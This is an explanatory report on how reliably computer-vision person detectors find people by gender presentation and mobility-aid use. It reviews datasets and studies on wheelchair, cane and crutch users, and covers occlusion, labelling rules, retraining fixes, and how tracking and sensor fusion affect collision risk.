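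This group is too small to support a conclusion. If a detector missed 5% of the group, and its results for photographs of the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. People who chose both "she" and "they" would count in the "she" group, so the published results don't show them separately from the rest of that group.

FACET has a label for people who seem to have attributes "outside of the gender binary", but labellers applied it to only 95 of about 50,000 people. Mask R-CNN found 98% of those included in the test. Even if all 95 were included, it missed only about one more person than it would have at its rate for masculine-looking people. The model's outlines were worse for this group, with 92% passing the usual accuracy threshold compared with about 98% for the other groups. With at most 95 people, the margin of error is at least 5 points,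 so this needs a larger test.

The FACET label also depends entirely on appearance. A nonbinary person in a plain shirt and jeans would probably receive a masculine or feminine label, while a man in a theatrical costume might not.

Neither FACET nor FHIBE records who is transgender. A transgender woman who uses "she" is in FHIBE's "she" group, and FACET's labellers would have judged her by how she looked. These tests therefore provide no evidence on whether detectors miss transgender people more often than others. Any difference would have to come from something visible, such as an unusual combination of build, hair and clothes.

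### Clothes that nobody has tested

Gender presentation depends heavily on clothing, but these audits reduce it to two large groups. A detector could find nearly all the women in a test and still often miss women in long black robes, if few women in the test wore them. The same problem could affect men in long robes, because their results would be averaged with those of men in trousers.

FACET labels headscarves, and FHIBE's outlines mark headwear and distinguish full-body garments from separate tops and trousers. An auditor could use these labels to compare miss rates without collecting new photographs, although "full-body garment" would group a robe with a summer dress or overalls. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for person detection.

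Gender-nonconforming dress, such as a bearded person in a skirt, is harder to study because neither collection labels it directly. An auditor could search for examples by combining FHIBE's labels for pronouns, facial hair and clothing, but would probably find very few. A proper test would need more volunteers, ideally photographed in several outfits at the same distance and in the same light, so that only the clothes changed.

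## How well wheelchair users and other mobility-aid users are detected

The large audits of street images and everyday photographs did not compare how well detectors find people with and without mobility aids. Most of the evidence about aid users comes from engineering projects in which a team films people with wheelchairs, walkers, crutches or canes and trains a detector to recognise them. Many of these teams want a machine to respond differently to aid users, for example by keeping a traffic light green for longer.

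Papers on detecting people who use mobility aids often confuse two questions. The first is whether a detector trained on general images finds these people as reliably as it finds others. The second is whether a specially trained detector can identify the aid.

A detector can find most people who use mobility aids but mislabel many of them. Suppose a specially trained detector draws boxes around 95 of 100 people with canes, but labels 60 of those 95 "pedestrian" and only 35 "cane user". It has missed 5% of the people and labelled 35% correctly. If its makers publish only the score for the "cane user" label, a reader could easily conclude that it overlooks most people with canes. A car can brake for a person under either label, but a traffic light system that gives cane users extra time must identify them as cane users.

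A good naming score is also weak evidence about ordinary detectors, because it depends on special training they have not had. Nearly all published results are about naming. Only one study seems to have compared people with and without aids using ordinary software, and it did not measure miss rates.

### A hospital robot and a surveillance camera

Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg published an early study of identifying people's mobility aids, *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (2017). They wanted a robot to adjust its speed and route to the person it was guiding. They recorded over 17,000 images at the university and in a Frankfurt hospital, with a camera one metre above the floor. To protect privacy, their detector used only depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour.

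The detector learned to distinguish five groups: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with someone pushing them, people with crutches and people with walkers. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, average precision was 65% across the five groups and ranged from 39.5% to 89.6%. In many of the errors, the detector found a person but assigned them to the wrong group. It labelled 32% of people with walkers as pedestrians, and it labelled 24% of people with crutches as pedestrians and another 27% as people pushing a wheelchair.

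In a separate test, on images where only pedestrians were labelled, Vasquez and colleagues counted a detection as correct whichever of the five names the detector gave the person. They did not report the same measure for the hospital images, which would have shown whether the detector found people with aids as often as people without them.

The robot also tracked each person and updated its label from frame to frame. On difficult footage, where people often blocked each other from view, this raised recall from 65% to 73%. In a final trial, the robot had to lead pedestrians to the stairs and people with aids to the lift. It chose correctly in all 13 runs, eight of which involved an aid. However, the people it guided were from the researchers' own lab, and eight correct runs are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 30% for people with aids.

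In *Mobility Aids Detection using Convolution Neural Network (CNN)*, Mukhtar, Cree and colleagues (2018) trained a detector for surveillance video to draw separate boxes around people and mobility aids. Their software counts a person as disabled if that person's box is close to an aid's box. A person can therefore still get a box when the detector misses the aid.

The reported accuracy of 92% comes from short test videos with only 38 labelled objects. The detector found all 20 people but only 15 of the 18 mobility aids, and it found only one of the three walking frames. The test is too small to show much about how well the detector finds or names objects.

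### The only comparison with ordinary detectors

*X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) added wheelchairs and canes to a driving simulator and generated 72,000 images, in which wheelchair users appear 18,803 times and cane users 25,575 times. The cane users represent blind people who sweep a long cane ahead of them, not people who lean on a walking stick. To check their results on real scenes, the researchers also labelled 383 images, mostly from YouTube videos, showing 264 people in wheelchairs, 209 with canes and 1,021 others.

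They tested two ordinary versions of Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects. One was trained on COCO and the other on Cityscapes, a collection of street images. Neither was trained on the new images. The table shows average precision for the outlines, in percent, averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Training images | Test images | No aid | Wheelchair | Cane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
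| COCO | Simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Cityscapes | Simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| COCO | Real | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |

In all four tests, the networks scored less than half as high on wheelchair users as on people without an aid. This gives good reason to suspect that ordinary detectors miss wheelchair users more often, but the scores can't be converted into miss rates. The ground truth outlines the person and the wheelchair separately, so a network loses points if its outline of the person includes part of the chair. If the person covers 6,000 pixels and the network's outline adds 4,000 pixels of chair, the overlap score is 0.6. The network has found the person, but the outline passes only three of the ten thresholds.

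The paper gives only an average score across ten thresholds for each group. Separate scores at the 0.5 threshold would show more clearly how many people the networks missed. Zhang and colleagues write that off-the-shelf models are "unable to handle persons in wheelchairs", but this claim is stronger than their results support.

Average precision also tends to be lower for small groups, which might explain part of the difference between wheelchair users and people without an aid. But group size can't explain why wheelchair users scored so far below cane users, who were about as rare in the images.

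Cane users scored higher than people without an aid. In the real images, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to easier scenes, since most of the cane users were alone and near the centre. But cane users also scored higher in the simulator, so having an aid does not by itself make a person hard to outline. For wheelchair users, the difficulty more likely comes from sitting and from the wheelchair hiding parts of the body. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that pedestrian detectors perform worst when lower-body joints are hidden.

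Another weakness is the small number of people in the test. The real images come from about 80 videos, so the 264 wheelchair users probably include many of the same people counted more than once. The simulator had only 28 pedestrian figures. The networks are also several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a current detector such as YOLO26.

*SAFER-Activities* (2026) tested ordinary COCO-trained pose-estimation software on wheelchair users. It reports that knees, ankles and heads were the hardest points for every model to locate. Like other pose tests, this doesn't show how often a detector would miss someone.

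### Adding wheelchair users to the training images

Zhang and colleagues then trained the COCO version of the network on their simulated images, still with a single label for all people. Its score in the simulator rose to 62.8% for people without an aid, 47.4% for cane users and 31.3% for wheelchair users. Wheelchair users made up about 8% of the pedestrians in the simulated images, a far larger share than in any driving dataset, yet the network's score for them was still about half its score for people without an aid. A shortage of training examples is therefore unlikely to fully explain the low score.

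In a further experiment, the network had to classify the type of person and outline the aids as well. In simulated towns it had not been trained on, it scored 38.0% for people in wheelchairs and 33.2% for the wheelchairs themselves. These scores fell to 26.0% and 20.9% when the test also used aid designs that were absent from training. This drop matters because real wheelchairs vary much more than the handful of designs in a simulator.

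The network scored less than 1% on canes in every test. Small errors sharply lower overlap scores for thin objects. If a cane is three pixels wide and the network's outline is one pixel too far to the side, the overlap score is 0.5, and if it is two pixels off, the score is 0.2. The network could still recognize cane users, with a score of 54.8% in the new towns, so it must have picked up some sign of the cane or of how the person moved or stood.

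A network trained only on simulated images scored 5.1% for wheelchair users in real images, compared with 28.2% for one trained on real images and 30.3% for one trained on both.

### Why aid users can get the highest scores

In some naming studies, detectors score higher on people with aids than on everyone else. *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2024) introduces the Bowling Green Vulnerable Pedestrian dataset (BGVP), which contains 2,000 pictures, mainly from the internet. Each of the 5,932 people in the dataset has one of four labels: child, elderly, non-vulnerable or "with disability". The disability label covers people of any age with a wheelchair, walker, scooter, crutches or cane.

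After training on these pictures, all five detectors in the study did best on the disability label. Averaged across the five, average precision was 64% for that label and 42% for non-vulnerable people.

But this doesn't show that the detectors found people with aids more often. If a detector labels a grey-haired pedestrian "non-vulnerable" when the ground-truth label is "elderly", the error lowers its score for both labels, even though it found the person. Errors like this are likely because one of the researchers had to guess who looked at least 50, and it is much harder to tell a 45-year-old from a 55-year-old than to recognise a wheelchair.

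The label also pools all the aids, so good results for wheelchairs could hide poor results for canes. The test set has only 196 pictures, which would include roughly 90 people with aids if the pictures were divided evenly. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the detectors often failed to detect a pedestrian at all in pictures with dark backgrounds, whatever the category.

### Finding and naming at a crossroads in Graz

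*A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023), from Graz University of Technology in Austria, separates the two questions most clearly. The team filmed 34 volunteers without disabilities at a campus crossroads, from the height of a traffic camera. The volunteers walked unaided or used wheelchairs, rollators (wheeled walkers), crutches or canes.

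The researchers trained several sizes of the detector YOLOv5 on part of the footage and tested them on the rest. The table gives the results for the largest size, in percent. The counts are of appearances in the test images, so each volunteer is counted many times.

| Group | Appearances | Named correctly | Found but misnamed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3,058 | 89.7 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Wheelchair | 1,660 | 96.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
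| Rollator | 787 | 92.1 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| Crutches | 979 | 70.1 | 29.0 | 0.9 |
| Cane | 540 | 64.3 | 34.1 | 1.7 |

In each group of mobility-aid users, the detector missed fewer than 3% of people, but it mislabeled about a third of cane users and nearly as large a share of people with crutches. If the paper had reported only the share of people the detector labeled correctly, cane users would have seemed the most likely to be missed.

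People without an aid had the highest miss rate, but this may come from the labelling. Mohr and colleagues labelled someone as a cane or crutch user only if the aid was visible to the human eye, and as a pedestrian otherwise. The group without an aid therefore included cane users too far away for the cane to show, along with other small figures across the road, and these are the people a detector is most likely to miss. So the table doesn't show that canes or crutches make people easier to detect.

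In another experiment, Mohr and colleagues tested naming alone by cutting each person out of the image using the hand-drawn box and training 11 image classifiers to name the aid. Every classifier was correct for at least 98.9% of wheelchair users, but accuracy ranged from 73% to 81% for crutches and from 74% to 85% for canes. Thin aids are therefore hard to name even when the person has already been located.

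Requiring a detector to identify mobility aids can also make it miss people. The Graz detectors discarded every box that scored below 0.4. If a detector gives the same person 0.35 for "crutch" and 0.35 for "cane", both boxes are discarded and the person is missed, despite strong evidence that someone was there. To prevent this, Mohr and colleagues trained versions that also give a score for the general label "person".

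They report that this reduced both false detections and misses. For the largest detector, false detections fell from 609 to 226, but missed people rose from 227 to 264. Misses also rose for the smallest detector. The two middle sizes seem to have improved, but their original results are identical to each other in every group, which suggests a copying error. The general label is a sensible idea, but these results don't show that it helps detectors find more people.

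The low miss rates in the table apply only to a detector trained on footage from the same crossroads. A detector without that training could do much worse. The researchers split the footage by time, which reduced the chance that the same volunteers appeared in both training and testing but did not rule it out.

### Heat cameras at traffic lights

*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* studies detection as a way to give people more time to cross the road. Its dataset has 11,196 thermal images from cameras at an intersection, taken in all four seasons and at different times of day. The 12 categories include people with wheelchairs, rollators, crutches, walking sticks and the canes used by blind people.

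This study also tested whether a detector could identify the type of mobility aid. A version of YOLO designed for thermal images and trained on the dataset reached an average precision of 95.1% at an overlap threshold of 0.5. The published scores are averages over all 12 categories, including cars, so they don't show how well the detector recognised any particular aid. A poor result for a rare aid could have little effect on the average.

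Even with such a high score, the traffic light can give people too little time to cross. It adds green time when the detector recognises someone who needs it, and stops adding time once the detector no longer finds such a person on the crossing. In a test, when one frame without a detection was enough to end the extension, only 32% of the crossings got enough time. Requiring two such frames in a row raised this to 95%.

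Even a low error rate per image can make an error likely at some point during a crossing. The system processed an image from each camera about every 0.36 seconds, or about 41 images in a 15-second crossing. If errors were independent, a detector that recognises a person in 95% of images would recognise them in all 41 only about 12% of the time. In some of the lost detections, the system probably still drew a box around the person but labelled them as someone without a restriction. The results don't separate these cases from missed people.

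### Nine categories in a Montréal car park

*PMMA*, from Polytechnique Montréal, has the most detailed set of categories. Its more than 28,000 images show volunteers in a car park, filmed from a pole four metres high. The nine categories distinguish, for example, someone walking with a walker from someone resting with it, and someone pushing an empty wheelchair from someone pushing an occupied one.

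Seven detectors pretrained on COCO were fine-tuned on these images and then tested on identifying the categories. The best, YOLOX, had an average precision of 49.5% over all nine categories and ten overlap thresholds. It scored 72.2% for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1% for pedestrians without an aid and 8.8% for cane users. No detector scored above 14.0% for cane users.

Canes scored low mostly because the detectors gave cane users the wrong label. All seven detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians, and they also confused wheelchair users with walker users. On the main test video, YOLOX combined with one tracking program produced 30,304 pedestrian boxes, compared with 17,383 in the ground truth, but the total number of boxes was only about 10% too high. This is consistent with the detector finding many of the cane users but labelling them as pedestrians. Such mislabelling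 also helps explain why pedestrians scored lower than wheelchair users, since each wrong label counts as a false pedestrian detection.

The volunteers were graduate students, and none used a mobility aid in daily life. They shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes during a single day of filming. A detector could learn to recognise those seven objects without learning much about mobility aids in general.

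The test results suggest that detectors can do much better on footage from a recording they were trained on. Some of the test images came from a recording that had also supplied training images. On these, the best tracking score for cane users was above 60%. This score measures both detection and whether the software keeps following the same person. On a separate recording, every method scored below 10% for cane users. The camera position also differed, so training on the same recording may not explain the whole difference, but the separate recording is the better guide to how a detector would do at a new site.

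*PMMA* and the Graz dataset are both public and could help answer the question these studies leave open. Both studies started with detectors already trained on COCO to find people. A researcher could run those original versions on the images and count how many people in each group get a "person" box. The scoring would have to allow for the fact that a box around a person and a wheelchair is larger than a box around the person alone. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

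### A wheelchair moving backwards

Volunteers who borrow a wheelchair tend to use it in the usual way, but some wheelchair users don't. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has often described her test of simulated self-driving vehicles. In the simulation, they ran over a friend of hers who moves backwards in a wheelchair by pushing off the ground with her feet.

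According to Treviranus, the developers said the software had not yet learned enough about people in wheelchairs, so they trained it on many more examples. In the next test, it ran the friend over again, with greater confidence. Treviranus thought the software had learned how wheelchairs usually move and predicted that this one would go the other way.

This is a first-hand anecdote about an informal test. It gives no miss rate, number of runs or comparison with people without wheelchairs, and other researchers can't repeat the test without knowing which software Treviranus used. If the interpretation is right, the software detected the wheelchair but predicted its movement wrongly, so the error was not a failure to find the person.

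The story is still a useful warning, because more examples of typical behaviour could make software more confident in a wrong judgement about an atypical person. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues caution that classifiers with a fixed list of wheelchair types can give a confident answer for an aid that is not on the list. Neither the story nor their caution shows how often such errors happen.

### Scooters, powered wheelchairs, prostheses and guide dogs

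Evidence on other aids is very limited. The best source on mobility scooters is the New Zealand surveillance study. Mukhtar and colleagues found that the detector correctly labelled 63 of the 64 scooters and 112 of the 134 wheelchairs it detected in photographs. It labelled 18 of the wheelchairs "person". These figures don't show how many scooters or riders it missed. BGVP also includes scooters, but only under its single label for disability.

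Powered wheelchairs are heavier and often faster than manual ones, so a vehicle that has to secure one or predict its path may need to tell them apart. Ahmed and colleagues found that every model they tested recognised a smaller share of powered wheelchairs than of manual ones. Their test set had only 47 images of powered wheelchairs and 147 of manual ones, so the differences between models are very uncertain. They also had to remove 75 *PMMA* images in which the wheelchairs were labelled as powered but described in the dataset as self-propelled. The test measured whether models named the type of wheelchair correctly, so the lower scores for powered wheelchairs don't mean that a detector would miss their users more often.

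None of these datasets has a category for people with prostheses. A prosthetic leg under trousers may make no difference to detection. A running blade or a visibly missing limb changes the outline of the body and could affect detection, but staged recordings with borrowed aids can't test this.

Guide dogs have no category either. The heat-camera dataset has a category for a person with a dog, but it counts the dog, like luggage, as a burden that slows people down. The traffic light would give that person up to three extra seconds, while a blind person with a recognised cane would get up to eight and a louder sound signal. If a blind person crosses with a guide dog but no cane, the detector could correctly label them as a person with a dog, and the light would still give them the wrong kind of help.

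## Why posture, hidden limbs and labelling rules affect detection

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ordinary networks scored far lower on wheelchair users than on people without an aid, but the scores don't show why. A wheelchair hides part of the body, lowers the head and makes it unclear where the box around the person should end. Wheelchairs are also rare in training images. Some of these factors make a detector miss people, while others lower its score even when it finds them.

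### Hidden legs and posture

The best evidence on posture comes from Khoshkdahan and colleagues' audit of 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. The image labels marked 17 points on each person's body, such as the nose, elbows and ankles, and recorded whether each point was hidden. A program used these points to work out whether the person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was sharply bent. A separate label recorded which way the person faced.

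All eight detectors missed people more often when a body point was hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average gap in miss rate was 21.1 percentage points for hips, knees and ankles, 12.2 for shoulders, elbows and wrists, and 4.7 for eyes, ears and noses. The detectors also missed people more often when the person's legs were straight and close together or the person's arms were straight. The average miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind.

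The table compares YOLOv12-S, a small general detector with large gaps, with Cascade R-CNN, which had the lowest miss rate. The first row for each threshold is the overall miss rate in percent, and the other rows are gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | Threshold | YOLOv12-S | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 0.25 | 19.8 | 5.6 |
| Left ankle hidden or visible | 0.25 | 32.7 | 6.4 |
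| Left hip hidden or visible | 0.25 | 25.8 | 5.7 |
| Nose hidden or visible | 0.25 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Overall miss rate | 0.75 | 62.0 | 10.8 |
| Legs together or apart | 0.75 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| Arms straight or bent | 0.75 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Seen from the side or from behind | 0.75 | 7.7 | 4.1 |

A parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees and hips too, so the ankle gap also includes the effect of hiding other parts of the body. The audit counted a point as hidden even when the person's own body blocked it. Someone seen from behind has a hidden nose but a fully visible head, so the small gap for the nose doesn't show how well detectors find people whose whole head is covered.

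The audit has no separate group for wheelchair users, so it gives no miss rate for them. Seen from the side, a wheelchair can hide the hips and parts of the legs. The audit suggests that a detector that does badly when a car hides those points will probably also do worse when a wheelchair does. The gap could be very different in size, since a car often hides the whole lower body, while a wheelchair leaves the knees and feet visible from many angles.

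The detectors found people in the audit's "legs apart" group more often, and that group includes people with bent knees. But the audit also doesn't show that sitting makes people easier to detect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues treat the group as roughly equivalent to people who are walking, and a walking person's bent knee looks quite different from the knees of someone seated in a wheelchair.

### Where the box should end

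Suppose a wheelchair user seen from the side fits in a box 50 pixels wide and 110 tall, and the person and chair together fit in a box 100 wide and 130 tall. The labeller draws the smaller box and the detector draws the larger one around it. The boxes share 5,500 pixels and together cover 13,000, so the overlap score is 0.42. At the usual pass mark of 0.5, the scoring program counts the person as missed and the detector's box as a false detection, even though the detector found the person.

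The score would be the same if the labeller had included the chair and the detector had left it out. From the front, a chair adds less to the box. If the person's box is 60 by 110 pixels and the combined box is 70 by 120, the overlap is 0.79, which passes. A mismatch in labelling rules can therefore look like a problem with side views. An auditor can check for this by counting wheelchair users who got a box with an overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 separately from those who got no box.

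Such mismatches are likely because datasets follow different labelling rules. Zhang and colleagues note that outlines of people in Cityscapes include the bags they carry or wear, while those in COCO do not. *PMMA* treats a wheelchair and the person in it as a single unit, while Mukhtar and colleagues drew separate boxes around people and their mobility aids.

Some labelling rules even put the person in a different class. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines a "person" as someone who moves on their own legs and a "rider" as someone who relies on a device to move, which includes wheelchair users and cyclists. Kitware's *MEVA Annotation Definitions*, a set of rules for labelling video, puts a motorcycle and its rider in one box labelled "vehicle". The *nuScenes* detection task merges adults, children, police officers and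 construction workers into one "pedestrian" class, but ignores wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices.

The Cityscapes rule that wheelchair users are labelled "rider" may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' Cityscapes-trained network scored much lower on wheelchair users than their COCO-trained one. If the researchers kept the "rider" and "person" labels apart in training, the network would have been trained not to label wheelchair users as "person". But this can't explain why the COCO-trained network also did badly on wheelchair users.

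### Low height, rarity and confusion with other objects

A seated person fills fewer pixels than a standing one at the same distance. Small size hurts some detectors more than others. In the *PMMA* tests, YOLOX had an average precision of 14.8% for figures smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 49.9% for medium-sized ones, while CenterNet had 46.9% and 48.9%. A parked car can also hide a wheelchair user completely, which more training can't fix but a higher camera might.

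Training data contains few labelled boxes for wheelchairs, and even fewer different wheelchairs. The nuScenes dataset has 503 boxes for wheelchairs and 208,240 for adult pedestrians, according to *data card nuScenes*, a summary of its labels. Others counted only 18 different wheelchairs in the dataset, so a network trained on these boxes gets repeated examples of the same few chairs, with about 28 boxes per chair on average.

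However, detectors don't always miss rarer groups more often. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' images, people with straight arms were three times as common as people with a sharply bent elbow, yet all eight detectors missed the people with straight arms more often. Someone with straight arms and legs close together forms a narrow upright shape that may look like a post, but the audit did not test this explanation.

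Wheels can also cause a detector to confuse a wheelchair with a bicycle or motorcycle. Zhang and colleagues included a class for two-wheeled vehicles partly to help their network tell them apart, but the network still often confused them. In real images, it also labelled some cyclists as wheelchair users. The same kind of problem can affect pedestrians who are pushing something. In the 2018 Uber crash, the software kept changing its label for a woman walking with a bicycle.

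### What tests of body points add

Testing software that marks body points can show which parts of a wheelchair user it has trouble locating. For *WheelPose* (2024), Huang, Pei and colleagues collected 2,464 images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos, doing activities from conversation to basketball and dance. They tested an ordinary network that first draws a box around each person and then marks the body points.

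The network's average precision for boxes was 71.5% at an overlap threshold of 0.5 but only 28.5% at 0.75, so many of its boxes were in roughly the right place but fitted badly. Examples in the paper show boxes that cut off part of the body and wheelchair users who got no box at all. Average precision over ten overlap thresholds was 3.2% for people who appeared at medium size (32 by 32 to 96 by 96 pixels), compared with 36.1% for larger ones. This is worrying because people in street images are often that small. But Huang and colleagues give no matching results for people without wheelchairs, so we can't tell from this test how much of the problem is due to the wheelchair.

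Huang and colleagues looked through their results and found that the network did well on wheelchair users facing the camera, who look much like anyone else sitting down. When a person turned and the wheelchair hid part of the body, the network sometimes placed the legs on the wheels or even on an elbow. This fits the finding that detectors do worse when the lower body is hidden, although the team did not count how often these errors happened.

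*SAFER-Activities* reports more recent results for ten ordinary pose models, tested on 8,324 labelled appearances of people in a laboratory. The best model placed 98.6% of hips, 89.8% of knees and 88.8% of ankles close enough to the correct position. The weakest placed 91.9% of hips, 72.8% of knees and 71.4% of ankles. The paper describes knees, ankles and heads as the hardest points for every model, but in its results the two weakest models did worst on wrists. Like *WheelPose*, the paper had no comparison group without wheelchairs.

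### Repair by adding real images

Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained YOLOv12-S further on the street images in CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.25, the gap between people with hidden and visible left ankles fell from 32.7 to 20.9 points. At 0.75, the gap between people with their legs together and those with their legs apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, and the gap between straight and bent arms fell from 7.7 to 4.3.

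But the gap between people seen from the side and from behind grew from 7.7 to 11.5 points. The overall miss rate fell from 62.0% to 56.8% at a threshold of 0.75, but rose from 19.8% to 22.9% at 0.25. Whether the extra training made the detector safer depends on the threshold and on which people it most needs to detect. A person crossing in front of a car usually appears from the side, so the wider gap is a serious problem.

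Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of adding images of wheelchair users to the training data. The table shows how well their COCO-trained network outlined people in real images after different kinds of further training. The scores are average precision in percent, averaged over ten overlap thresholds.

| Further training | No aid | Wheelchair | Cane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
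| Simulated images | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| Real images | 39.0 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| Both | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

Real images raised the score for wheelchair users by 5.7 points but lowered it by 9.8 points for people without an aid and by 11.4 for cane users. The gap between wheelchair users and people without an aid shrank mostly because the network got worse at outlining people without an aid.

Some of the loss may come from the scoring. After the further training, the network had to tell people with and without aids apart, so it could lose points by giving someone the wrong label. The researchers also had only 383 real images for both training and testing, which is very few for teaching a network about street scenes. Further training does not always lower the score for people without an aid. When the researchers started from the Cityscapes-trained network and used real images, that score rose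 slightly, from 35.7% to 37.6%, while the score for wheelchair users rose from 4.5% to 29.4%.

### Repair with synthetic people

Training on simulated images alone made Zhang and colleagues' COCO-trained network much worse at outlining every group in real images. It also made the Cityscapes-trained network much worse at outlining cane users and people without an aid, but barely changed its very low score for wheelchair users (from 4.5% to 5.1%). Adding simulated images to the real ones raised the score for wheelchair users slightly, by 2.1 points for the COCO-trained network and 0.6 points for the Cityscapes-trained one. The large gains inside the simulator mostly did not carry over to real images.

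*WheelPose* had the opposite result. Huang and colleagues placed computer-generated people in wheelchairs in front of varied backgrounds and trained their network further on 70,000 of these images. On the real YouTube images, average precision for boxes, averaged over ten overlap thresholds, rose from 35.2% to 69.5%. At a threshold of 0.5 it rose from 71.5% to 90.8%, and at 0.75 from 28.5% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement came from better-fitting boxes, but the rise at 0.5 suggests the network also found more people. The score for body points rose less, from 63.1% to 67.9%.

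The wheelchairs were important to this gain. When the researchers trained the same network on similar synthetic images of people without wheelchairs, the box score fell to 31.0%. They seem to have used the test images to choose the best version of each network from 30 rounds of training, which would make the results look somewhat too good. This choice is unlikely to explain a score that nearly doubled.

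It is unclear why synthetic images worked so much better in Huang and colleagues' study than in Zhang and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues generated 8,750 pedestrian figures and Zhang and colleagues had only 28, but this greater variety doesn't seem to be the reason, because switching from a standard set of figures to the 8,750 barely changed the box score (from 68.7% to 68.5%). Realistic backgrounds don't seem to be the reason either, because real photographs gave a lower box score (64.4%) than computer-generated rooms (69.8%). The tasks also differed, as Zhang and colleagues' network had to outline people and name their aids.

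The synthetic images also made the network worse in some ways. It located about 19% fewer hips than before, although 76% more ankles. It sometimes detected a person in an empty wheelchair, and it predicted legs for people who had none, because all the synthetic people had four limbs. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the network became worse at finding people without wheelchairs, the main drawback in Zhang and colleagues' study.

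Thirteen wheelchair users, all with spinal conditions, rated how easy the synthetic movements were and how often they made them. Removing the lowest-rated 10% of movements raised the box score by only 0.4 points. Two people with artificial legs, interviewed separately, wanted the software to use a body model that matched their bodies.

### Separate classes, reweighting and better detectors

Another option is to give mobility-aid users their own classes, but there is little evidence that this helps a detector find them. Across tests in Zhang and colleagues' simulator, the score for wheelchair users ranged from 26.0% to 38.0% with separate classes, compared with 31.3% with a single label for all people. *PMMA* has nine classes but no version with a single "person" class for comparison.

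Reweighting makes errors on a rare group count more during training. No published study seems to have tested it on mobility-aid users. When Wilson and colleagues tried it for skin tone, the gap shrank by only about a point. It may work even less well for wheelchair users, because a network would mostly learn more about the same few chairs in the training data. It also can't fix a rule that labels wheelchair users as riders or ignores them.

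Switching to a better detector is the simplest fix, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors with lower miss rates generally had smaller gaps. If 40% of people had a hidden left ankle, which is close to the average for all body points, YOLOv12-S would have missed about 39% of them and 7% of everyone else. Cascade R-CNN would have missed about 9% and 3%. It would miss far fewer people with hidden ankles, but they would still be about three times as likely to be missed as other people. The audit doesn't report false detections, so some of Cascade R-CNN's advantage could come from drawing more boxes in general.

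## What happens after a missed or wrong detection

A car or robot rarely acts on a single image. Its cameras take many images a second, and other software follows each person from one image to the next, adds readings from other sensors, predicts where the person is going and decides whether to brake. These steps can make up for a missed detection, but they can also go wrong when the detector has found the person. A gap of a few percentage points between groups in single-image detection rates can therefore lead to almost no difference on the road or to a much larger one.

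### Missing someone once or many times

Tracking software links detections of the same person across video frames. It predicts where each person's box should be in the next frame and looks for a new box nearby. If it finds none, it usually keeps the person on its list for a short time, so one missed frame does little harm. Many trackers also wait for several matching detections before adding someone new, which keeps out false detections but delays the response to real people.

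Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

But if the detector misses someone because of their appearance, such as an unusual wheelchair or a dark coat against a dark wall, the same problem will usually affect the next frame. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same one person in five in every frame and always finds everyone else, but an audit of single images would report the same 20% miss rate.

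Most detectors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of people are hard to detect, and the detector misses them in 90% of frames and everyone else in about 12%. Its overall miss rate is still 20%, but it would miss about 3.5% of all people in ten frames in a row, nearly all of them from the hard-to-detect group.

Two groups with the same miss rate in single images can therefore face very different risks. To measure the difference, an auditor would need to use video to count how many people in each group the system never detects and time how long it takes to detect the others. Nobody seems to have published such an audit for gender, skin tone or mobility aids, so the detection gaps found in the street audits can't be converted into a difference in collisions.

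A person also looks larger as the car approaches, so a detection gap often means the car detects someone later. Suppose a detector finds people only once they are 50 pixels tall, and its camera shows a standing adult at that height from 60 metres away and a wheelchair user from 46 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 14 metres, so it can easily stop in time for both. At 100 km/h, it needs 55 metres. Even if it brakes the moment it detects someone, it stops just short of the standing adult but hits the wheelchair user at about 41 km/h.

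### Combining cameras with other sensors

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the camera. Suppose a camera system misses 20% of people and a lidar system misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 2% of the time. If the lidar misses only people whom the camera also misses, that rises to 10%.

The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If the software reacts when either sensor detects a person, it misses 2% of people in the independent case but reacts to both sensors' false detections. If it reacts only when both do, it has fewer false alarms but misses 28% of people.

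Real sensors probably fall between these extremes. Lidar works in the dark, where a camera may fail, but a parked car can block both.

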